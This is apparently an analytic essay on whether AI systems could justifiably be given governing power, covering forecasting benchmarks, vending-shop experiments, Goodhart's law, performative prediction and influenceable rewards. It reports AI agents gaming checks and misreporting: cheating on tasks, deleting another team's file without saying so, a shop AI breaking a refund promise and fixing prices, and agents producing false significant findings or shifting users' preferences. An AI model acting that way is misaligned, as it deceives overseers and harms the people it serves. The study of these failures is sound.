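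- The environment is regular enough to offer reliable signs of what is going on or what will happen next.
- The expert has had the chance to learn those signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick stocks don't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any public sign that a share will do well. Confidence isn't evidence of skill in either case, since people can be very confident without having any.

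Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A government that masses troops on the border because it expects a neighbour to attack may likewise provoke the attack and take it as proof of good judgement.

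Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. Kahneman and Klein report that these experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that long-range political forecasting is close to impossible for anyone. They point out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls, but that nobody could have known how.

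That conclusion is too pessimistic about short-term forecasts. In later tournaments, Tetlock found that some people were reliably better than others at forecasting questions that resolved within about a year, and AI systems now do well on such questions too. But success on these questions doesn't show that people or AI systems can forecast the effects of a pension reform, which take decades to appear.

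These findings weaken the human claim to govern well as much as the AI's. A finance minister with thirty years in politics may have worked on two or three pension reforms and seen the full results of none. If nobody has had the chance to learn from results, long experience is poor evidence of skill, and ministers can't justify keeping power by appealing to their intuition.

Defenders of the duty to consult AI go further and cite the same article as evidence in favour of machines. Kahneman and Klein do say that algorithms beat people where the signs are weak, because algorithms pick up faint patterns and apply them consistently, but there must be some pattern to pick up. They also think that building such an algorithm requires, among other things, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Banks have all three for loans, since thousands of past borrowers either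 repaid or didn't. Nobody has comparable records of pension reforms or wars. Today's AI learns from text of every kind and may be able to form a judgement without such records, but people would still need them to check whether the judgement was any good.

### Disputed evidence about tired judges

Some of the evidence against human judgement has also weakened. The academic case for consulting AI cites ego depletion, the theory that all efforts of self-control draw on one limited store of mental energy. In 2016 a team led by Martin Hagger tested the theory in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tested it again in 36 laboratories in 2021 and also found very little effect.

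The same case draws on a 2011 study of eight Israeli parole judges by Shai Danziger and colleagues. The judges granted about 65% of requests just after a meal break and almost none just before the next one. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose anyway, tended to come last before a break. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for this. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner showed that part of the drop could arise if judges avoid starting long cases just before a break, because favourable rulings take longer.

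Most of the case against human judgement still stands, since Meehl's and Tetlock's results don't depend on fatigue or hunger. But the parole dispute shows that track records can be hard to interpret. Researchers had more than 1,000 rulings by the same few judges on the same kind of question, and they still disagree about what the pattern means.

### How many decisions it would take

Suppose, generously, that someone could look back at each major decision and say whether the AI's choice or the human one was better. How many decisions would it take to show that the AI is better more often than not? If its choice is better in a share p of cases, the number needed is roughly

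n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two were equally good, a gap large enough to count as a finding would appear only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the AI's advantage if it is real. For p = 0.6, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.41) ÷ 0.1, or about 13.9, and squaring that gives 194.

| Share of decisions in which the AI's choice is better | Scored decisions needed | Years at four major decisions a year |
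|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 195 |
| 60% | 194 | 48.5 |
| 70% | 47 | 12 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |

A government that started in 2027 would therefore make its 194th decision in 2075 and then have to wait for the results. Versions of the AI no longer in use would have made most of those decisions.

Scoring mistakes greatly increase the number of decisions needed. If historians pick the wrong winner in one case out of four, an AI that is really better 60% of the time will appear better only 55% of the time, and the number needed rises from 194 to about 780. Counting wins also doesn't measure how much good or harm each decision does. An AI that chose better in 60% of decisions could still do more harm than good if one of the other 40% led to a war.

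Supporters of handover have two good replies. First, fifty countries could pool their records and reach 194 decisions within a year. That would help, though fifty governments responding to the same financial crisis provide much less evidence than fifty separate crises would. Second, supporters expect superintelligent AI to be far better than people, and the table shows that a large advantage would become clear within a few years. So the number of decisions may not be the main obstacle for a very capable AI, but someone would still have to score them.

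A supporter might also ask why anyone should wait for statistical significance. After five years and 20 decisions, an AI that is better 60% of the time would typically have won 12. Chance alone would produce at least 12 wins about a quarter of the time. Even so, someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely should be about 81% confident that the AI is better more often than not. That is a good reason to listen to the AI, and people often act on less. The same record is much weaker proof to someone who started out sceptical.

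### Same data, different answers

Good data might make scoring easier. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 73 teams of researchers the same survey data and the same claim to test, that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The data covered 31 countries and up to five survey waves between 1985 and 2016. The teams knew they would be co-authors whatever they found, so they had little reason to chase a striking result.

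The teams still disagreed. In about a quarter of the 1,253 statistical models they ran, immigration significantly reduced support, in about 17% it significantly increased support, and in the rest it had no clear effect. The teams drew 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate ones for different measures of immigration. They rejected the claim in 54, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data were insufficient to decide. Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' choices, expertise and prior beliefs, but these explained only 5% of the variation in results.

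In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) thinks distrusting social science because of this would be an overreaction. The teams had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, so they were testing several claims at once. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke largely accept the point about specifying claims carefully, but add that they wanted to recreate a situation social scientists commonly face. Engzell's fair criticism suggests that a narrower question would bring more agreement, but "did the AI govern better?" is far broader than any question those teams had to answer.

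It is also unclear whether politics explains the disagreement. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed data from the same teams and reported that researchers' views on immigration were associated with their results. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, replied that the association depends on a coding error that in effect left out 80 results against it, from four teams.

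In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, running each 20 times on the immigration question. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Claude Code supported the claim in 2 of its runs and Codex in 3. The researchers then told the agents to choose whichever defensible results best fitted the claim. Claude Code now supported it in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates had hardly changed, while Codex supported it in only 5.

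Less direct pressure has had mixed effects. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing views on immigration. The agents' results tended to support the views they were given, even though most of the analyses passed an independent review. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) found the same effect with the same model, but not with two newer ones.

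The newer models had a different weakness, a tendency to report false findings when asked for compelling ones. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job programme that had no effect and asked four agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". Depending on the model, the agents reported a statistically significant effect in 54% to 98% of cases. A government that asked such an agent for evidence of its own success would probably get it, even if its programme had no effect. So AI can make evaluation much cheaper, but people would have to set the question and the method before anyone looked at the results.

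### What trials and natural experiments can settle

Evidence about policy can be very good when the method is fixed in advance. In another simulated trial by Gunsilius and colleagues, with 2,000 participants, the job programme raised employment by 9.6 percentage points. A test chosen beforehand detected this effect 99% of the time. The trial assigned places in the programme at random, so the participants left out showed what would have happened without it.

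Governments sometimes run real trials of this kind. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so it held a lottery to allocate them. Researchers led by Amy Finkelstein and Katherine Baicker compared winners with losers. After about two years, insurance had clearly reduced depression and financial strain but had not significantly improved blood pressure or cholesterol. These were solid answers to questions people had argued about for decades, yet both supporters and opponents of expanding Medicaid quoted them, partly because the two sides disagreed about how much such benefits are worth.

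In a natural experiment, events rather than a lottery determine which group gets the treatment. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania didn't, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states. They compared the changes in employment, using Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise. Employment in New Jersey rose by about 2.3 full-time jobs per restaurant relative to Pennsylvania. The gain narrowly missed statistical significance, but there was no sign of the job losses that many economists expected. An AI agent that reanalysed the data for Gunsilius and colleagues found a similar gain of about 3 jobs.

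A randomised trial still needs an honest analyst, because randomising doesn't remove every choice from the analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts use data from a randomised trial to test the claim that AI help slows programmers down. The share of analyses that supported the claim differed by 66 percentage points between analysts primed to doubt it and analysts encouraged to hunt for support. These were older models, however, and the encouragement was blunt.

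A government could test an AI decision-maker in the same way. It could let the AI plan road repairs in half of its towns, chosen by lot, and then compare the state of the roads in the two groups. If the AI's plans gave an average town better roads than 69% of the towns without it, the government would need about 63 towns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figure were only 58%, it would need nearly 400 in each group. Such a trial is a realistic way to establish a duty to defer to the AI about road repairs. It won't work for whole countries, since there are only about 200 of them and no one could assign them to AI rule by lot.

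### Estimating the road not taken

For decisions that happen only once, researchers can still try to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In 2015, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller did this for German reunification. They used a weighted average of Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands that closely tracked West Germany's economy before 1990 to estimate how West Germany would have fared without reunification. Reunification appears to have lowered West Germany's annual income per person by an average of about 8% of its 1990 level up to 2003.

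That is an impressive estimate for a unique event, so the claim that nobody can ever learn what would have happened otherwise is too strong. But the estimate holds only if no other big shock hit West Germany and the comparison countries differently after 1990. It also covers only the effect on West German incomes, and hardly anyone would decide whether reunification was right from that alone.

Defenders of consulting AI suggest a more ambitious method, using computers to simulate how history would have gone under other choices. Such simulations could be useful where people can first test them against real events, for example by checking whether they reproduce what happened in New Jersey. Without such tests, the comparison is only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions. If an AI picked 67 because 67 came out best in its model of the economy, 67 would probably come out best again when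 the model was rerun in 2045, even if the model was wrong.

### If nobody can tell who chose better

The academic case for consulting AI includes two replies to these difficulties. The first is that AI only has to decide better than small groups of people, not perfectly. The second is that if it is hard to tell whether the AI chose the best option, it must be equally hard to tell whether it did any real damage.

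This doesn't follow, because people can recognise a terrible result without being able to rank the good ones. People may never know whether 67 or 68 was the better pension age, but they would notice if pensioners were starving. Harm can also occur before anyone detects it. Factories used asbestos for decades before doctors established that it was killing the people who worked with it.

Because people recognise disasters, an AI might also build a record of avoiding them. But disasters are rare. Suppose comparable human governments suffer one of Estlund's six disasters about once every fifty years. An AI would have to govern for about 150 years without one before people could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. Fifty countries governed by AI could accumulate 150 years of experience in three years, but wars and epidemics often strike many countries together, so three years without a disaster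 would be weak evidence.

Suppose the reply is right, and people can't tell whether the AI or the ministers decide better. The argument from better performance depends on the premise that AI will make the decisions of government better than people do. That premise might still be true, but nobody would have the evidence to justify a duty based on it. Opponents of AI rule also couldn't claim that humans govern better, so they would have to defend human rule on other grounds, such as a right to self-government.

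### Duty, permission and the burden of proof

If officials have a duty to defer to an AI, others can justifiably blame them for refusing, so the duty should rest on evidence that a reasonable official could be expected to accept. Trials can supply such evidence for road repairs. It doesn't yet exist for the larger decisions, so an official who keeps the final say over those isn't ignoring it. The duty to consult an AI needs much less evidence.

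If nobody knows whether an AI would govern better, it is easier to justify allowing it to govern than to show a duty to let it. A town that can't tell whether the council or an AI plans better bus routes does nothing wrong by trying the AI for a year, as long as it can stop. Handing government to an AI is different because it also binds everyone who objects. A drug regulator doesn't approve a pill just because nobody has shown that it is harmful, and people could reasonably ask for at least as much care before an AI governed a country.

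Where performance is concerned, the burden of proof falls on anyone who says there is a duty to switch, whether to an AI or back to ministers. A supporter of AI government may suspect that this simply favours whoever is already in power. But if an AI had governed for a century and someone proposed bringing back ministers because they would decide better, that person would need evidence too.

People who give an AI the final say may be unable to get it back, while those who keep it can still hand it over next year if the evidence improves. But if the AI really is much better at governing, waiting could lead to many deaths. A government can avoid some of this harm by following the AI's advice whenever the advice is convincing. That won't help where officials dismiss the advice they most need, as Bentham's Bulldog expects them to.

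## Check whether skill shown in tests carries over to government

There are few clear tests of who governs better, so supporters of AI rule may look for evidence elsewhere. Bentham's Bulldog would have AI prove itself first on lower-stakes decisions, such as those made in running a company. Voters already judge candidates in much the same way. Few presidential candidates have been president before, so voters look at how they ran a state or a business. AI systems now have records in forecasting, business and simulated economies, each of which resembles part of a government's work.

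### Forecasts that people can score

ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the people who did best in Tetlock's later tournaments. Half the score comes from questions about data series such as interest rates, and half from "market questions" about events, which the organisers take from betting and forecasting sites.

The test squares the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened has an error of 0.2², or 0.04. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters had an average error of about 0.039 on market questions, and the best AI had about 0.059. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI ranked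 above the superforecasters on market questions. Across all questions, Cassi's system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

But the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on an estimate of how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment objects to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair.

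The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs, or bots, the same questions in the same months. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The score is roughly 100 × ln(b ÷ h), where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the professionals gave. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for six seasons.

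| Season | Bots' score | Probability the bots gave to what happened, relative to the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons and in neither of the last two. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, but the bots as a team have nearly caught up. A minister who wants a forecast of next year's inflation rate now has good reason to ask an AI.

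Ministers also need to know what a policy would do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes two kinds of question that ordinary forecasting tests leave out. Conditional questions are about what will happen if, say, the government raises the pension age, while causal questions are about what will happen because it does. The answers can differ: if governments tend to raise the pension age when the economy is already weak, poverty could be higher afterwards even though the change did nothing to cause it.

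About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found in a test that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems are probably better, and the institute is preparing another test. For causal questions, it is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Real pension reforms don't allow this comparison, but the game allows it only for an imaginary country.

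Forecasting tests also don't measure how well AI chooses what to ask. In trials by Good Judgment, AI wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or missed the political context. AI may quickly get better at this, but a good score on other people's questions isn't evidence that it has. For example, a perfect forecast of the pension fund's balance does little to help roofers if nobody asks how many of them can still work at 67.

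Some of the AI's accuracy may come from copying human forecasters. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that forecast by August. A ministry considering a new law would usually have no market forecast to start from. But copying can't explain all of the AI's accuracy, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

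### Running a shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI-testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and didn't accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks it could have bought for $15. By December 2025, with newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks had become rare. That same month, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* described how they had talked a similar AI shopkeeper into giving away its stock. An AI in government would also face people seeking favours, who can be at least as persistent as those reporters.

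Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI manages a vending machine. In the first version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with $2,218 on average. The one person who tried it finished with $844. But in the worst of its five runs, Claude sold nothing and ended with $476. An investor with many shops might care mainly about the average, but a country has only one government, so it should care a lot about the worst run.

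A harder version covers a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Newer models have probably earned more. Claude's methods matter at least as much as its earnings. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It raised its score by promising a customer a refund and never sending the money, and by agreeing to fix prices with other AI-run machines when it competed against them.

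Success in business is evidence of planning, bargaining and persistence, which governments need. But a company can treat profit as its goal, and customers who dislike the company can usually shop elsewhere. Pensioners can't easily switch to another state pension, so a good test of government would have to measure how the AI treats people who can't leave.

### Setting taxes in a simulated economy

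A more direct test would have AI make policy. Salesforce researchers led by Stephan Zheng tried this in 2020 with a system called the AI Economist. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while the AI set their income taxes. The workers learned to earn as much as they could under each tax system, and the AI learned to adjust the taxes in response. Its taxes scored 16% higher than those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though some workers learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes.

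The researchers scored each economy by multiplying its total income by a measure of equality from 0 to 1. Suppose one tax system yields an income of 100 and equality of 0.5, and another yields 80 and 0.7. The second scores higher, 56 to 50. A voter who thinks a fifth of national income is too much to give up for that gain in equality would choose the first, and the AI's success doesn't show that this voter is mistaken. The simulated workers also couldn't vote, strike or emigrate, which are some of the main ways real people respond to taxes they dislike.

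People may soon try AI government on a small scale outside simulations. Nesta, a British innovation charity, describes a company's plan to have a council of 17 AI agents, modelled on historical figures, run an island in the Philippines. We won't learn much from the experiment about who governs better unless someone compares the results with those of a similar community under human rule. People who choose to live there will also probably agree with the island's aims more than random citizens would.

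### Training on answers that a computer can check

AI has improved especially fast in mathematics and programming, partly because of how developers train it. The method works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem and has a program that can check the answer.
2. The model makes several attempts, say eight.
3. The program gives each correct attempt a 1 and each incorrect attempt a 0. If two are correct, the average is 0.25.
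4. The developer adjusts the model to make attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Here the correct attempts count as +0.75 and the incorrect ones as −0.25.
5. The developer repeats this with a very large number of problems, making them harder as the model improves.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that training of this kind had raised a model's score on an American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. Mathematics suits the method because a computer can check an answer almost instantly, at little expense, and regardless of how confident it sounds. Forecasts are harder to use because developers have to wait for the outcome, although they can train a model on past events it hasn't seen.

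A recent proof shows how valuable this checking is. When a globe turns, points on its axis stay on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, leaves some smaller space in place like this. (Technically, the question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace.) In December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that proves the answer is no by constructing a transformation that leaves none in place. According to the Spanish mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, a formal version passed computer proof checkers, which verify that each step follows from earlier ones.

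A mathematician can check the proof of this result without trusting Claude. As McGrath argues, moral judgements have no such independent check. A developer could train the model on people's ratings of its moral arguments, but that would reward it for persuading the raters as well as for being right. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that Claude can reason, but much weaker evidence that it would judge well about pensions.

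### When the score becomes the goal

Training or testing an AI for government would require a measurable substitute for governing well. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Suppose a government tells an AI to reduce the share of pensioners below the poverty line. Fifty pensioners are €10 a month short of the line and ten are €300 short. With €500 a month to spend, the AI can reduce the poverty rate most by giving €10 to each of the fifty and nothing to the ten poorest. Before the rate became a target, it may have been a fairly good guide to how pensioners were doing. Human officials can make the same mistake, but an AI that searches more thoroughly may find more ways to improve the number without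 helping people.

The policy with the highest score tends to be worse than its score suggests, even when the scoring is unbiased. Suppose an AI scores 1,000 policies, and half of the variation in the scores comes from real merit and half is random error. If both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring policy will on average be only half as far above the average as its score suggests. It is still a good policy, so random error alone is no reason to ignore the scores. Goodhart's law is more harmful when a policy can raise its score by making people worse off.

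AI developers call a similar problem reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks "while violating its intent". The best current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results across the full range, including these:

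| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The exact rates are uncertain: the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

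The low scores give handover some support, because they suggest that frequent cheating isn't inevitable. But a system that cheated in 0.8% of cases and made 10,000 decisions a day would cheat 80 times a day. Gray Swan can also count only the cheating it recognises, and cheating is easier to recognise when everyone agrees what doing the job properly means. People who disagree about how to help pensioners may also disagree about whether lifting the fifty over the line was cheating.

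Cheating can make an AI look more skilled than it is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that pass tests by finding information they wouldn't have in realistic use. In a low-stakes trial of AI government, people would need to inspect how the AI got its results as well as count them.

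Bad habits can also carry over from one task to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents, some of which were shown a teammate's cheat that had counted as a success. On a new problem, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. If a ministry used many agents that could read one another's work, a single successful cheat might spread quickly.

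### The case that general ability carries over

Supporters can reply that AI has repeatedly done well in new fields after sceptics explained why it wouldn't. In 2025, for example, the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they didn't seem good at producing new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he wrote that he had changed his mind, partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. AI agents then held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his new view.

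The best of these forecasters are usually specialised systems built on general models, but Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. If a forecasting gap can close that fast, we can't safely assume that AI will stay bad at conditional questions or at choosing what to ask.

Some evidence also comes from tests closer to policy. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, many of them about political messages. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. This accuracy is impressive, and it held for studies that weren't published when the model was trained. But the experiments measured what people said just after reading something, so they don't show whether the model could predict how a pension reform would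 affect people's lives over decades.

This record makes it likely that AI will become very good at many of the factual and technical parts of governing. It gives less reason to trust AI with the whole job, because abilities and habits don't always improve together. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Voters have long experience of which strengths tend to go together in human candidates. A mayor who ran a city honestly for ten years will probably be fairly honest as a minister. People have much less experience judging whether an AI that is honest in a simulated shop would be honest in office, and developers may replace the model within months.

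Researchers could test whether success in one setting predicts success in the next. They could rank 20 models by their results in a simulated business, have each run a real one, and compare the rankings. With 20 models, a correlation of at least about 0.44 would be statistically significant, though models from the same developer would add less evidence because they resemble one another. If the rankings matched well, researchers could repeat the test with bounded public services, such as road repairs in randomly chosen towns. A series of successful predictions would be a much better reason for trust than a high score on any single test.

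Each step should add something the earlier tests left out, such as people lobbying the AI or a problem its instructions don't cover. AI could also forecast the results of policy trials before anyone runs them, which would test its grasp of cause and effect. Independent inspectors should look for harm that the official score misses, and the AI shouldn't be able to tell which decisions they will examine. Supporters would need to say beforehand which results would count against their view, since otherwise they could blame every failure on an old model. Good results could justify deferring to AI on a growing list of bounded tasks. They could also make it reasonable to expect good decisions on similar untested tasks, provided people had already agreed what those decisions should achieve.

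## Check whether the decision-maker can change the standard

An AI that reads scans has no influence over the tumours it looks for, but a government partly shapes what its citizens want. If citizens rate a government highly, it may have served them better or led them to want less.

### How lower expectations can win

Suppose a city asks residents every year to rate its bus service out of 100, and the current rating is 60. Policy A adds more buses, and residents would rate the improved service 65 by the standard they use now. Policy B leaves the service unchanged and runs a campaign about how bad buses are elsewhere. Residents come to expect less, so they rate the same service 68.

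| | Rating by today's standard | Rating by the lowered standard | Rating the city collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 68 | 60 |
| Policy A | 65 | 73 | 65 |
| Policy B | 60 | 68 | 68 |

An AI that the city scores on satisfaction picks B, by 68 to 65. But A scores 5 points higher on either standard if residents use the same one for both policies. The satisfaction scores are misleading because residents judge A by one standard and B by another. Nobody has lied or altered the figures, and residents really are more satisfied under B. In the usual examples of Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking a fixed goal, whereas here the goal itself has changed.

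The city could detect this by also asking residents to rate an imaginary service, such as a bus that runs every twenty minutes and is late one day in five. If that rating rises by 8 points too, residents' standards have dropped and the buses are no better. A 2004 study led by Gary King used this method. People in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for seven decades. When the researchers used ratings of imaginary citizens to adjust for people's standards, the order reversed. The city could also check figures that opinion can't alter, such as waiting times and road deaths, which Policy B would not improve.

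Policies are harder to compare when one of them changes what people care about. Suppose Policy C cuts half the bus routes and persuades residents that quiet streets matter more than frequent buses. Policy A is better by the residents' old standard, and C is better by their new one. Judging both policies by the same standard no longer settles which is better, because someone has to choose the standard.

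### Predictions that help make themselves true

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it thinks the borrower may default. The high rate makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the data that result once people act on its predictions. A loss function ℓ measures the model's error on each case Z. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it helps to bring about:

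PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one has produced. In symbols, θ* is stable if θ = θ* minimises

E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Researchers can check whether the current model is stable by testing every rival on data collected under the current model's influence, but to check whether it is optimal, they would have to test each rival on the data that would result from using that rival instead.

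Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction, and the same arithmetic fits a bus service. Suppose 70% of people in the north of a city want more buses and 30% in the south. The city adds buses where its model predicts demand, and people who get buses come to rely on them. For every 10 points by which a prediction is above 50%, the true figure rises by another 2 points. Below 50%, it falls in the same way. These are the results for the north, with the south as a mirror image:

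| Model | Share it predicts will want more buses | Share who then want them | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model looks perfect because it predicts 75% and the result is 75%, but the prediction itself caused 5 of those percentage points. The optimal model's prediction is exaggerated because this pushes northerners towards agreement, and a group that agrees is easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the model has the smallest error. Residents might be better off under a third arrangement that neither model would identify.

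Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss function is suitably well behaved and a small change to the model has only a small effect on people. Under somewhat stronger conditions, repeated retraining also leads to a stable model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that without such conditions, the only stable model can be the one with the highest risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a problem with no stable model, which can happen when officials act once a prediction crosses a threshold. If a city adds buses whenever its model predicts crowding and removes them otherwise, either prediction makes itself wrong, because adding buses relieves the crowding and removing them causes it.

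Stability makes a track record hard to interpret. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, the data that a stable model produces can't refute it. An AI could run a city for decades and correctly predict each year what residents would want, but the record wouldn't show whether they would have wanted something else under a different government. A political party in power for as long could have the same kind of record.

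### Rewards that an AI can influence

Forecasters in these models only predict, whereas a government acts to achieve something. Developers train many AI systems to maximize reward, a number that stands for how well the system has done. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the AI can change the person whose preferences set the reward.

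In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. Bob would hate the first dose, which counts as −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further dose at +100. After three doses the total is +100, which is higher than if the AI had left him alone. Bob would object to this beforehand but be pleased afterward. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by every standard that Bob might come to hold.

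A developer therefore has to decide which Bob counts. They compare eight ways of deciding, including these six:

| Whose judgement counts | Where something similar is in use or on offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Recommender systems that learn from clicks | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Common methods of training chatbots on human ratings | Ignores what the person wanted before |
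| The person at the start | Learning someone's preferences once, then pursuing them | Can lock in early wants, even harmful ones |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Earlier research proposals | Gives up on helping people improve on that |
| One privileged version of the person | Proposals to follow people's ideal wishes | Someone must choose the version |
| Every version, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | The researchers' own proposal | May permit only doing nothing |

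The paper's central finding is that common training methods most resemble rules that can reward an AI for influencing people. Each of the eight rules either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many cases the AI could do nothing.

An AI that plans further ahead can have more to gain from changing people. Suppose residents resent the campaign in Policy B and rate the buses at 50 in its first year, then at 68 every year afterwards. Policy A gets 65 every year. An AI that plans for one four-year term chooses A, which totals 260 to B's 254. An AI that plans for ten years chooses B, which totals 662 to A's 650. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than anything the AI could get without it, the best plan over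 a long enough period always includes the change. Planning only for the short term doesn't solve the problem, because it favors things like clickbait, which people click on today and regret later.

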